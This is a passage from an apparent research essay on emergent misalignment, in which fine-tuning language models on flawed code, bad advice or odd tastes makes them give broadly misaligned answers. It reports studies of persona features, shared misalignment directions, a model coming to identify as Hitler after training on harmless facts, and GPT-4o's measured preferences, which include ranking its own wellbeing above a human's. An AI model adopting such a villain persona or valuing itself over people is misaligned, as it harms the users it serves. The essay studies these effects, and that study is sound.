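The other explanation is that the models have learned a type of character from human writing. Suppose that one programmer in a thousand is malicious and always plants a flaw, while one in ten is careless and leaves a flaw half the time. A single flawed program is then far more likely to come from a careless programmer than a malicious one. But a careless programmer would write ten flawed programs in a row only once in 1,024 tries, so after ten in a row, the programmer is about ten times as likely to be malicious as careless. If fine-tuning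 works a little like this inference, the model comes to write as a malicious person would, including about politics. A teacher who plants flaws for students to find would explain the ten programs just as well, which fits the result with the security course.

### A moral kind or a stock villain?

To see what had changed inside their models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many separate features. They identified the ten features that most strongly controlled the effect. The strongest responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and several others to sarcasm. Some of the misaligned models produced written reasoning before answering that mentioned adopting a "bad boy persona".

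Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis on four models from three families. Training on subtly harmful advice gave misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. Increasing a single feature in one model, without any such training, raised its rate to 62%. The researchers then searched a million web pages for text that activated such features. Many of the pages were about villains, domination or manipulation, and some were fan-site descriptions of fictional characters.

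The features that counteract emergent misalignment also look more like manners or roles than like goodness. In one model, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%. Several features in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* concern kinds of advice, such as planning and peer support.

Nadaf's experiment supports the same conclusion. Nadaf had a model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's internal state reflected who seemed to be speaking. Blocking this difference while the model trained on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking an equal number of random directions left the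 rate at 27.5%. Adding the difference to the original model raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to as much as 45.4%. The model therefore already had something like a reckless character before anyone trained it to misbehave. However, the experiment used only one model, and blocking the difference also stopped that model from learning to give the bad advice.

Models can become misaligned even when their training data contains nothing wrong. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. The model then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time, while training on popular tastes had a notably smaller effect. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, describes another experiment in which the training data included 90 harmless biographical facts, such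 as a person's favourite composer. The facts fitted Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. Bad taste in music could easily be part of a stereotype of an unpleasant person, but it shouldn't be part of a moral kind.

These results favour the stereotype, though models could have learned both. Villains in stories mostly harm people, so a model that had learned what villains are like would agree with a moral philosopher about most ordinary cases.

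*What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, describes emergent misalignment as mildly good news because it suggests that training an AI to behave well in one area may make it behave better in others. But it expresses doubt that the "goodness" inside a model is real goodness. It gives the example of an older model that refused to explain how to gut a fish on the grounds that this was unethical. The model seems to have learned how to sound disapproving better than it learned which activities deserve disapproval.

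### How much do the models really agree?

If separately trained models represented badness the same way, that might be evidence that they had found something in the world. Several studies report a shared representation. Soligo (2025) found that models fine-tuned on flawed code, bad medical advice and dangerous sports advice had changed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is identical. Removing the direction found in one model also made the others behave well. Nadaf measured a similarity of 0.90 between three such models, against 0.11 for comparable random changes.

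Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Three of the five most influential heads were the same in all three models. Restoring the five heads to their original state in the model that gave bad financial advice reduced the share of its answers that were misaligned from 50.7% to 12.5%.

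But Nadaf, like Haseeb and Tahir, compared models that began as copies of one original, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a different learner would represent badness. Vetter and colleagues provide better evidence because they found similar features in different model families. They also found that training examples based on the pages associated with one model's feature could misalign a model of another generation. Still, all these models learned from human text, much of it probably from the same web pages.

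There are also doubts about the size and consistency of the effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it is broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal state before fine-tuning partly predicts which answers will go wrong. Nadaf, using a smaller model, could not reproduce the contrast with the security course in the model's own answers. Models trained on flawed code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5–8.0%. This matters because the contrast was one of the best reasons to think that the models respond to intent.

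Vetter and colleagues acknowledge criticism by Gupta and others that the usual test is unrealistic and sensitive to the choice of questions and cut-offs. Another language model usually labels which answers are misaligned. In one study that used the same method, this judge agreed with each of two people on more than 90% of answers, so it probably applies ordinary human standards. But this agreement can't show that those standards match a moral kind, especially as the judge too learned them from human text.

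### Preferences that grow more alike

Other evidence comes from what models prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, many times and in both orders. They then gave each outcome x an average value μₓ and a variance σₓ², which allows for inconsistent choices, so that the chance of a model choosing x over y is

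P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x is worth 1 more than y on average and each has a variance of 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

More capable models had more consistent preferences. The largest had cyclic preferences (x over y, y over z, but z over x) in less than 1% of the cases tested. The values of more capable models were also more similar to one another than those of weaker models. This is roughly what one would expect if morality is a kind that capable minds discover. Larger models were also more opposed to gaining power by coercion.

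Mazeika and colleagues suggest overlapping training data as a simpler cause. Some of the preferences are hard to explain as moral discoveries. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the same model may deny this preference if asked directly. They also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Shared data explains these results better, but the numbers may overstate the model's preferences, since a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't say that the lives are equal.

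A high similarity can also hide the disagreements that matter. Suppose that two models rate 500 outcomes, each as either +1 or −1. If they agree on 450 easy ones and take opposite sides on the 50 contested ones, their similarity is

(450 − 50) / 500 = 0.8

which looks like strong agreement, even though they disagree about every hard case. Researchers would need to score the contested outcomes separately to find out whether the models were converging on those too.

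*AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tracks which people, companies, countries and Pokémon current models value most. If the models turned out to share a favourite Pokémon, the preference would presumably have come from their training data.

### How to tell the two readings apart

The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* explains why it matters whether an AI's idea of good is natural in a strong sense or only resembles ours because the AI learned from our records. Some people think Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model from 2024, learned a fairly general idea of good. If that idea is natural in the strong sense, giving such systems more responsibility looks safer. If it only resembles ours, the resemblance could fail once a system optimises hard for its idea of good, as happened with the image classifiers' idea of an apple.

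The two readings make different predictions, and researchers could test several of them:

| Test | If the model has found a moral kind | If it has learned a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a misaligned model about advice that is popular but harmful | It recommends the advice | It rejects the advice because it is popular |
| Look for dull wrongs that villains in stories seldom commit, such as taking credit for a colleague's spreadsheet | They become more common along with dramatic ones | They increase much less |
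| Train a model only on text from before 1900, then fine-tune it to approve of murder | It also defends wrongs that most authors then accepted, such as denying women the vote | It mostly attacks what respectable authors then admired |
| Have the model optimise hard for its own idea of good | People still find the results good on reflection | The results become a caricature of virtue |

A reader of Woodruff's experiment proposed a version of the first test. The reader asked Claude Sonnet 4 for popular views it thought were harmful, and one answer was that people should follow their passion when choosing a career. A misaligned model that started to recommend this would seem to prefer harm, while one that still called it overrated might just prefer unpopular opinions. The reader expected a mixture of the two, such as telling people to take the best-paid job and spend the money on themselves.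 Because another language model decided which popular advice was harmful, the test would be more convincing if it used advice whose effects researchers had measured.

The test with old books is harder to pass, because a model would have to go beyond the moral opinions of nearly everyone whose writing it was trained on. Passing would be strong evidence for a moral kind, but failing would be weaker evidence against one, because people living before 1900 had much the same text and many of them failed too.

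The most direct test would use learners that had never read anything people wrote about morality. Researchers could simulate a society of agents that need food, rest and one another's help, and check whether a network trained to predict what happens to them formed a category for what is good for them. Boyd's account predicts that it would, as long as the things that meet those needs support one another. McDowell's account suggests that the network's category of harmful treatment would still differ from "cruel" in cases that only someone who shared the concern behind the word would notice. But the researchers would have to decide what the agents needed and how those needs were connected, so they could easily build in the cluster they hoped the network would find.
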